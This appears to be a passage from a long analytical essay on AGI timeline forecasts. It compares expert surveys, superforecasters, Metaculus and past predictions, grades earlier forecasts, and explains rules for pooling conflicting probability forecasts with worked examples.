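The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

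Both dates are conditional: they leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. To include it, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall probability by 2050 is therefore only 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That value is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is roughly 2057. The calculation assumes that probability rises steadily between those two years. It also combines medians from separate questions, so the result may not match any one expert's view. The superforecasters' unconditional median must likewise fall some years after 2047.

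The experts' date is ten years later than the 2023 survey's date for tasks, even though LEAP's AGI need not do physical work and may cost more than people. Several differences could explain this. LEAP counts only commercial products, while AI Impacts counted anything a leading laboratory could build within a year if it chose to. LEAP's experts did not have to assume that science would continue undisturbed. They also include many economists and policy specialists, although the institute found no systematic difference between the professions in its first three waves.

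The panelists expect a long delay between AI that handles substantial software tasks and AI that handles nearly all office work. In the same wave, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Superforecasters gave the earlier date on both questions, although they are often described as the sceptics about AI.

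LEAP has no question about the singularity, but in a closely related one, panelists rated how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, with the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave an 11% chance to level 10 and 24% to level 9, which is comparable to agriculture. They thought level 8, comparable to electricity, was the most likely. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered it nine months earlier, the expected level rose by 0.20 for the experts and 0.39 for the superforecasters.

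All these answers came before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported from a survey wave in late 2025 that AI benchmark scores had already risen faster than most panelists expected. The panel might therefore give earlier dates now than it did in May.

### Predicting what a panel will say

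No authority can certify that AGI has arrived, so the institute lets the panel decide. Forecasters predict whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists. This gives the question a definite answer, so the institute can reward accurate forecasts.

But the forecasters now have to predict people's judgement as well as the technology. An AI might meet the written definition in 2045 but not convince a majority of the panel until 2048, after testing in hundreds of occupations. Panelists might also raise their standards as they get used to capable machines, or lower them if "AGI" becomes an advertising term. Nobody knows who will be on the panel in 2050, or whether it will still exist. For any of these reasons, a forecaster who is sure about the technology could reasonably give a probability below 100%.

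A question from LEAP's first wave led to a dispute over how to interpret the answers. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked experts what percentage of panelists would then say each scenario best matched what had happened. The average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, presented the second figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

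Critics, including the blogger titotal, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning. In LEAP's case, one forecaster might be certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another sees a 30% chance of changes so dramatic that everybody chooses it and a 70% chance that nobody does. Both expect an average vote share of 30%, but the first sees no chance of a majority for "rapid" and the second sees a 30% chance.

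One of the institute's researchers at first defended reading the figure as a probability, pointing to published work on questions resolved by a group's later opinion. In December 2025 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The critics were right on this point, and the claim of "a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030" comes from the withdrawn version.

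They also complained about the scenarios. Even the "slow" one included AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, so respondents who expected less had no lower option. The researcher replied that "best match" covers outcomes beyond either end of the scale, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This is a reasonable defence, but if informed people disagree about whether a scenario has already arrived, their forecasts of when it will arrive are hard to compare.

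The 2026 AGI question avoids the confusion over vote shares because respondents estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event, that more than half the panel will agree. It is still uncertain how future panelists will apply the definition.

### Metaculus

Metaculus lets anyone submit a forecast and revise it at any time. Its main AGI question has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasts and asks when someone will publicly announce a single AI system that can do all of the following:

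- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it as a machine and can send it text, images and audio
- assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car from ordinary instructions, when connected to suitable robotic hardware
- answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a standard set of exam questions, and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt

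In February 2026 the forecasters gave a 25% chance of this by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. The September median, February 2033, is almost the same. In 2020 the median was about 50 years away. It was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, and has since shifted later by about two years.

The criteria make this date difficult to compare with the others. 80,000 Hours considers them too strict in one way and too lax in another. Robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, so the model car requirement could delay the date until long after AI can do most office work. But a system could also meet all four conditions and still be unable to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea. An AI that automated AI research but could not handle small car parts would not count, although it would matter far more for a singularity than such a system.

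One advantage of the definition is that several groups have used it. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 25% chance by about 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record and a strong interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. Differences in definition can't explain that gap of nearly two decades. The launch of ChatGPT between the two forecasts probably explains some of it, and the choice of forecasters probably explains some of the rest.

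### Who answers

The next table compares the groups. LEAP's dates are the unconditional ones, worked out as above.

| Group | Asked in | Event | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Every task | About 2032 | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Every occupation | – | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | About 2042 | About 2057 |
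| Metaculus users | February 2026 | Metaculus's four conditions | 2029 | 2033 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Metaculus's four conditions | About 2048 | – |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | Metaculus's four conditions | About 2029 | 2043 |
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | AGI, not clearly defined | 2026 | – |

AI Impacts has done the most to measure selection effects in its survey. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 15% took part, many of them for $50. Its *FAQ* says the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to reply. Almost everyone who started the survey finished it. About 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

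Some groups were still less likely to reply. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84% of the average rate, and they gave earlier dates than others for machines doing every task. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the overall date slightly earlier. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so this can't have changed the result much. Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a much larger effect than any of these biases.

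Even a representative sample of researchers isn't selected for forecasting skill, since publishing a paper on one type of algorithm doesn't require judging how a whole field will develop. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI rather than in forecasting. Superforecasters have shown skill on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but that skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away, and most of them know less about AI than the researchers do.

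*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts are for much less progress than leaders of AI companies predict. Those leaders see unreleased systems before outsiders do, but they also need investors, and people who doubted AGI was near would be less likely to found or run such a company. The panel's organisers chose its experts largely for their standing, which keeps out casual participants but may favour people who built their reputations on earlier kinds of AI.

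Metaculus users and Samotsvety members choose to spend time on AI questions, and both groups give early dates. They may have learned something that others have missed. People who already expect AGI soon may also be more likely to take up forecasting it. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations, but repeated surveys of the same people could if they recorded what those people believed before studying the subject.

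## How past dates and recent forecasts have turned out

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. Most of the dates that matter now are still in the future, so much of the evidence about forecasters' skill comes from shorter-term forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenue and mathematical results.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

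Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Stuart Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the middle of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. If a forecaster had dated only partial or superhuman AI, Armstrong used that date unadjusted, so the data include dates for different events.

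The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of them (21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the other 33) fell 16 to 25 years after the forecaster wrote. If the dates had been spread evenly over the following 75 years, only 13% would have fallen in that window. A cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but far enough away to avoid embarrassment.

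Fifteen of the dates had already passed by 2012, and those predictions showed a similar pattern. Forecasts of "about twenty years" therefore had a poor record. But such a forecast meant 1990 when made in 1970 and 2030 when made in 2010, and 2030 is close to several current forecasts. The 2010 forecast could still be right even though the earlier ones were wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Of these, 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 17% would fall in that range, so the data provide little support for the idea.

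The paper's other main conclusion, that experts' dates look just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset doesn't record who is an expert. It does record how each person reached the prediction, and 62 predictions are labelled "expert authority", the same number as the paper's "experts". The label seems to mean that someone relied on expert intuition, their own or another person's, without giving further reasons. The paper therefore counted AI researchers who used a model as non-experts and outsiders who relied on researchers' opinions as experts. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

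Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's actual background:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The table can't show who is right. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it.

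The paper also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting the arrival of human-level AI gets that kind of feedback.

Credentials have also been a poor guide in some famous cases. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) reviewed the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. The conference's organisers were among the best-qualified people alive, and expected ten researchers to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming concepts. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted that such optimism would fade, but he wrongly suggested that digital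 computers might be near their limits.

### Kurzweil's scorecard

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains dozens of predictions for 2009 and 2019, which makes his record unusually easy to check. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated in random order on a five-point scale from true to false. The volunteers allowed two extra years, accepting anything that had come true by 2011. In 2020 a larger group of volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019 in the same way, but without the extra two years.

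| | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 9 | 34 |
| Individual ratings | 531 | 3,078 |
| True or weakly true | 42% | 24% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 65% |

Kurzweil reviewed his own predictions for 2009 and counted 102 of 108 as right in one review and 127 of 147 in another. Independent graders also disagreed with one another. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports that another group of volunteers rated only 30% of the statements for 2009 true or weakly true, and 57% false or weakly false. That group's result is less reliable because it did not assess the statements in random order.

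A hit rate also depends on how the grader divides up the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though most local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives Kurzweil 50% for a passage whose only correct claim is that local roads would stay conventional. Many of his other predictions tend to succeed or fail together because they follow from his expectation that computers would keep getting faster.

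Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive for such specific claims made ten years ahead. They trusted Kurzweil's method of extending computing trends more than his personal judgement, because his self-assessments suggested that he learned little from his mistakes.

The fall to 24% suggests that his forecasts get worse with distance, though the stricter deadline probably accounts for part of it. Volunteers unanimously rated five of his predictions for 2019, on virtual reality and three-dimensional phone calls, as "false". Some readers suspected that he was usually right about what would happen but expected it too early. His 2005 forecast of a singularity in 2045 would become 2085 if his predictions typically take twice as long as he expects, or 2055 if they typically come true ten years late. Nobody has yet regraded the predictions for 2019 to check whether either pattern holds.

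### Forecasts that have already resolved

Recent forecasters have more often erred by expecting too little of AI. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics to 169 specialists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the first 38 questions to resolve. Four of them concerned AI performance, and the next table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

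| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

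The specialists expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on the AI questions but less accurate on the climate ones. Both groups expected clean technology to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

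Forecasters have underestimated some aspects of AI and overestimated others. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from an earlier set and found that Metaculus users had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024. Respondents predicted a score of 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best model scored 81%. They also predicted about half the revenue that AGI companies went on to earn.

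The most recent comparison is by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The next table combines his figures with LEAP's.

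| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, difficult programming problems | Median LEAP expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Median LEAP expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
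| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but still far too cautious. The time-horizon forecast went out of date almost immediately. The longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published the 3.1-hour result before the survey closed.

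Todd traces his errors to two causes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. On a steady exponential trend, a score that has risen from 2% to 4% next doubles to 8%, rather than rising to 6%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate. His one forecast that may prove too high is a median of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

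His verdict on company leaders depends on how one counts late successes. He suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Counting everything late as a miss gives a much harsher result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September had come true. One of the misses was a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. For planning when something will happen, the typical delay is more useful than the number of missed deadlines.

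### The mathematics forecast

The largest recent miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054, or about 29 years away. In September 2026, 21 months after the estimates, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

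Other groups' forecasts were closer, but still late. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) shows a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters, with a one-in-four chance before 2030. That date is almost twenty years earlier than the researchers' date, even though the Metaculus question sets a harder test by requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

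He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala drew a related distinction in 2012 between work that steady effort can accomplish and work that needs insight. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, because insight is hard to forecast. A lucky breakthrough on one problem would be weak evidence about AI in general, but Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

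This is a good reason to suspect that the same researchers' dates for other milestones are also too late. It applies most strongly to work whose results a computer can check, and less to managing a company or caring for patients.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its authors to calculate how fast the world was moving compared with their scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it moved half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%.

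Results varied widely by measure. The story predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's time horizon grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace. There are two figures because the graph published with the story contained an error and did not match the model behind the forecast.

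The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category first gave 58 to 66%, while taking them individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading their own work, thought the second method was the worse guide and chose the one that made them look less accurate.

In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the same calculation gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, so they moved their 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

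This calculation assumes that the shortfall of 2025 will last. But the later part of the story depends mainly on how much AI speeds up AI research, so that speedup should count for more than OpenAI's revenue or valuation. In February the speedup was behind the story's pace, though METR has since found evidence to the contrary at Anthropic.

The authors' own median forecasts were also later than the story's dates, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean those forecasts were too early. If progress continues at 65 to 75% of the story's pace, superintelligence would arrive between the end of 2028 and mid-2029. That is earlier than 2031, Lifland's median at publication for a somewhat easier milestone, AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

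### From short-range accuracy to long-range dates

Short-term accuracy would help in choosing among long-range dates if people who forecast well over a year or two also forecast well over decades. The 2022 tournament provides a partial test. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, so relying only on the most accurate participants would not clearly favour higher or lower estimates. However, the test concerns risks rather than dates, and 38 questions measure skill too roughly to rule out a modest correlation.

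The number of independent questions is even smaller, because one better model can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. If the tournament's four AI outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 500 using the specialists' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters', which favours the specialists by 65 to 1. If all four instead reflect a single surprise, that AI improved faster than expected, the average probabilities of 24.6% and 9.7% favour the specialists by only 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is probably closer to 2.5 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

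Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 share this problem. If training models to reason at length gave AI a one-off boost, nearly everyone's short-range forecasts would look too slow, but that wouldn't show that progress will keep exceeding expectations.

Benchmarks may also measure something different from the event that forecasters are trying to date. After Todd made his forecast, the top score on FrontierMath reached 94% about five times faster than he expected. Dividing the LEAP experts' remaining wait for AGI by five would move their date from 2050 to about 2031. That would make sense only if AI were overcoming the remaining obstacles to AGI as quickly as it is solving mathematics problems. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, and much of that work can't be checked against known answers. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment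 by now, and there has been none, despite the rapid rise in test scores.

Earlier forecasts show that a partly accurate record can mislead. The 1960 population formula stayed close to the actual population for three decades before it failed. Cotra came close on spending and chip prices but badly underestimated progress in algorithms, which mattered more. Moravec forecast desktop hardware well, but that is weak evidence about when AI will do people's work.

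Collections of famous predictions are an even worse guide, because bold claims attract attention and tend to be extreme. Dates for human-level AI are also biased because, until it arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. A forecast of 2100 could go unchallenged for decades, but if human-level AI arrives in 2032, every later date will be wrong at once. Celebrated successes can make forecasting look more reliable than it is. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics, but when enough forecasters make different guesses, a few will be right by luck.

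Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still have to learn how this skill declines on other kinds of question. AI systems may make that decline easier to measure because they can answer far more questions than a human panel can. They still can't provide a sample of decades-ahead forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

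The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he has, the result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence about which group to trust on later dates.

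## Combining conflicting forecasts into one

Anyone planning around human-level AI needs one probability for each date, but forecasters disagree. A pooling rule merges their forecasts into one, and the choice of rule can greatly change the result. In the example below, three standard rules applied to the same three forecasts give a 12%, 30% or 46% chance that human-level AI arrives by the end of 2028.

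### Making the forecasts comparable

Forecasts have to refer to the same event before they can be combined. A forecaster can turn a date for an Automated Coder into a date for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks by adding an estimate of the gap between them, but that estimate is also uncertain. Suppose the standard deviation is three years for the coder's date and two years for the gap. If the two are independent, their variances add (9 + 4 = 13), and the new date has a standard deviation of about 3.6 years. If a slow first step always means a slow second one, the standard deviations add instead, giving five years. Both steps depend on how much AI speeds up research, so the right figure is probably somewhere in between.

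Conditional forecasts need a similar adjustment. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance by 2030, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. A reader who sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out 2030 would lower that estimate to 0.75 × 60%, or 45%.

Some forecasts can't be converted into dates for human-level AI, so they don't belong in the same pool. Moravec's, for example, is for brain-equivalent hardware and leaves out software. When one group gives different dates for two wordings of nearly the same question, as the AI researchers did when asked about tasks and occupations, the two dates together should get the weight of one group.

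Old forecasts also give some probability to dates that have since passed. If F(t) is the forecaster's original probability that the event happens by date t, the corrected probability is:

(F(t) − F(now)) ÷ (1 − F(now))

The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If machines still cannot do this when 2027 begins, the chance for 2047 falls to 40 ÷ 90, or 44%. The median moves to the year by which the researchers originally gave a 55% chance.

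This adjustment accounts only for the passage of time. The researchers have also seen three years of unexpectedly fast progress, which should move their dates the other way, and the size of that change can't be calculated from their old answers. Where both exist, a new forecast is better than an adjusted old one.

### Choosing weights

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that a simple average, which gives every forecast equal weight, often beats elaborate weighting schemes. Economists call this the "forecast combination puzzle". The usual explanation is that calculating reliable weights requires a long record of past errors. With a short record, the weights mostly reflect luck, which reduces accuracy by more than good weights would improve it. Conditions may also change, so that the best forecaster of one decade does badly in the next.

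Human-level AI has not yet arrived, so forecasters have no track record on it, and their records on shorter-term questions are limited. One way to use those records is to multiply each forecaster's starting weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what actually happened. On the 2022 tournament's AI questions, this method favours the specialists over the superforecasters by between 2.5 to 1 and 65 to 1. The specialists gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. Combining the two forecasts gives 5% with equal weights, 7% with weights of 2.5 to 1, and 9% with weights of 65 to 1.

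The calculation assumes one of the groups has the right model, and with enough data it gives that group nearly all the weight. Both groups could easily be wrong about AGI, which is a reason to let track records influence the weights but not determine them.

Shared evidence matters at least as much as skill. Ten forecasters who read the same reports and use the same model will tend to make the same mistake. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources such a group is worth. If every forecaster is equally accurate and every pair's errors have correlation c, then n forecasters are worth:

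n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)c)

If each forecaster's error has variance σ², the average of n independent forecasts has an error variance of σ²/n. If the errors of any two forecasters have correlation c, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. The n correlated forecasts are therefore as accurate, when averaged, as n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones.

| Correlation of errors | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters | Upper limit |
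|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.26 | 9.91 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.70 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The limit is 1/c, however many people take part. A survey of thousands of researchers can therefore contain less information than forecasts from a handful of people who work from different evidence. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, a study of agreement between judges, concludes that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile, because each extra one adds so little.

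Nobody has measured c for AI dates, but it must be high within a team. A reader who gave each of the three AI Futures Project authors the same weight as the whole LEAP panel would count one body of evidence nearly three times. It makes more sense to combine forecasts within each team or method first, then pool the groups.

### Three pooling rules

A linear pool averages the probabilities. For each date, it takes the chance that each forecaster gives to arrival by then, multiplies it by the forecaster's weight and adds up the results:

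F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …

The logarithmic pool multiplies instead of adding. It raises each forecaster's probability density f (the height of the probability curve at a given date) to the power of the weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1:

f(t) ∝ f₁(t)^w₁ × f₂(t)^w₂ × …

Quantile averaging averages dates. It takes the date by which each forecaster sees a 10% chance and averages those, then does the same for 20%, 50%, 90% and every other probability p:

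Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p) + …

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo forecast the same event with normal (bell-shaped) curves. The curves have means of 2028, 2035 and 2050, and standard deviations of 2, 5 and 15 years, respectively. A year stands for its first day, so the end of 2028 is 2029.0. Each forecaster has a weight of one third.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Central 80% of the probability | Chance by end of 2028 |
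|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2 | 2025 to 2030 | 69% |
| Ben | 2035 | 5 | 2028 to 2041 | 12% |
| Cleo | 2050 | 15 | 2030 to 2069 | 8% |
| Linear pool | 2037.7 | 13.0 | 2026 to 2057 | 30% |
| Quantile averaging | 2037.7 | 7.3 | 2028 to 2047 | 12% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2029.3 | 3.2 | 2025 to 2033 | 46% |

The linear pool's 30% is the average of 69%, 12% and 8%. The pool's curve has a tall peak at Ana's date and a long, low stretch covering Ben's and Cleo's. The peak pulls the median to 2033, more than four years before the mean, so anyone who quotes a single date from a linear pool has to say whether it is the median or the mean.

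Quantile averaging produces one bell curve whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of the three forecasters' figures. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that when all the forecasts have the same shape, the method preserves it. The method can also put the peak where no forecaster expected it. Here the peak falls in 2037, a year to which Ana gave practically no chance. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) compares quantile averaging with probability averaging, using two normal curves centred on 1 and 3. Averaging the probabilities gives a curve with two humps, while averaging the quantiles gives one hump that moves from one centre to the other as the weights change.

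The logarithmic pool ends up close to Ana's forecast because she is the most confident. When the forecasts are normal curves, each forecaster's influence on the pooled mean is proportional to their weight divided by their variance. The three have equal weights, but their variances are 4 for Ana, 25 for Ben and 225 for Cleo, so Ana has 85% of the influence, Ben 14% and Cleo 1.5%. The pool gives only a 4% chance to a date after the start of 2035, although Ben and Cleo each put that chance at 50% or more.

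The choice of rule matters more here than a sizeable change in the weights. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 2028 a 30% chance and the logarithmic pool gives it 46%. Giving Ana half the total weight and splitting the rest between Ben and Cleo raises the linear pool's figure only to 39%.

### What the normal curves leave out

Real forecasts of AI dates are lopsided and include a chance of "never", while a normal curve is symmetrical and runs back into the past. Ana's curve gives 31% to dates before 2027, Ben's 5% and Cleo's 6%. If the event has not happened by then, the corrected chances of arrival by the end of 2028 are 55%, 6% and 2%. Correcting the pooled curve instead of the individual ones can give a different answer:

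| | No correction | Past removed before pooling | Past removed after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 30% | 21% | 18% |
| Quantile averaging | 12% | 5% | 5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 46% | 30% | 30% |

With the logarithmic pool, it doesn't matter whether past dates are removed before or after pooling. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) shows this for any evidence that eliminates some of the possibilities, and *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) shows more generally that updating every forecaster on the same evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first. With the linear pool, the order matters. Removing past dates before pooling restores Ana to her full third of the weight, while removing them afterwards penalises her for the 31% she put on them, much as weighting by record would. Either choice is defensible, but weighting by record as well as removing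 past dates after pooling would penalise her twice for one mistake.

Forecasts that give some probability to "never" cause more trouble for quantile averaging. If even one forecaster gives "never" a 20% chance, she has no date for 90%, so the average 90% date is undefined. The linear and logarithmic pools can treat "never" as one more possible outcome.

The logarithmic pool's answer depends on how finely the forecaster divides up the possibilities. Pooling the three full curves gives a 46% chance by the end of 2028, but pooling only the yes-or-no chances of 69%, 12% and 8% gives 23%. The first figure is higher because only the full curves include Ana's confidence about the exact year, which gives her extra influence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a study of how to elicit and combine forecasts, points out that the linear pool avoids this problem, because its probability for an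 outcome depends only on the probabilities that forecasters gave to that outcome.

### When each rule suits

The linear pool is exactly right if one forecaster has the correct model and the reader can't tell which. It is then equivalent to picking a forecaster at random and adopting that person's curve. This fits disagreements about how the world works, such as whether a shortage of computing power for experiments will stop AI research from accelerating.

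The logarithmic pool suits forecasters who each hold sound evidence that the others lack. Suppose one forecaster has good reason to give the event a 0.01% chance of happening before 2030, and puts 50% on the 2030s and the rest on later years. Another has good reason to give it a 0.01% chance of happening after the 2030s, and puts 50% on the 2030s and the rest on earlier years. The linear pool gives 50% to the 2030s, while the logarithmic pool gives 97%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as taking experts seriously when they give low probabilities, and suggests that it may explain why the logarithmic pool usually does better than the linear pool on real data.

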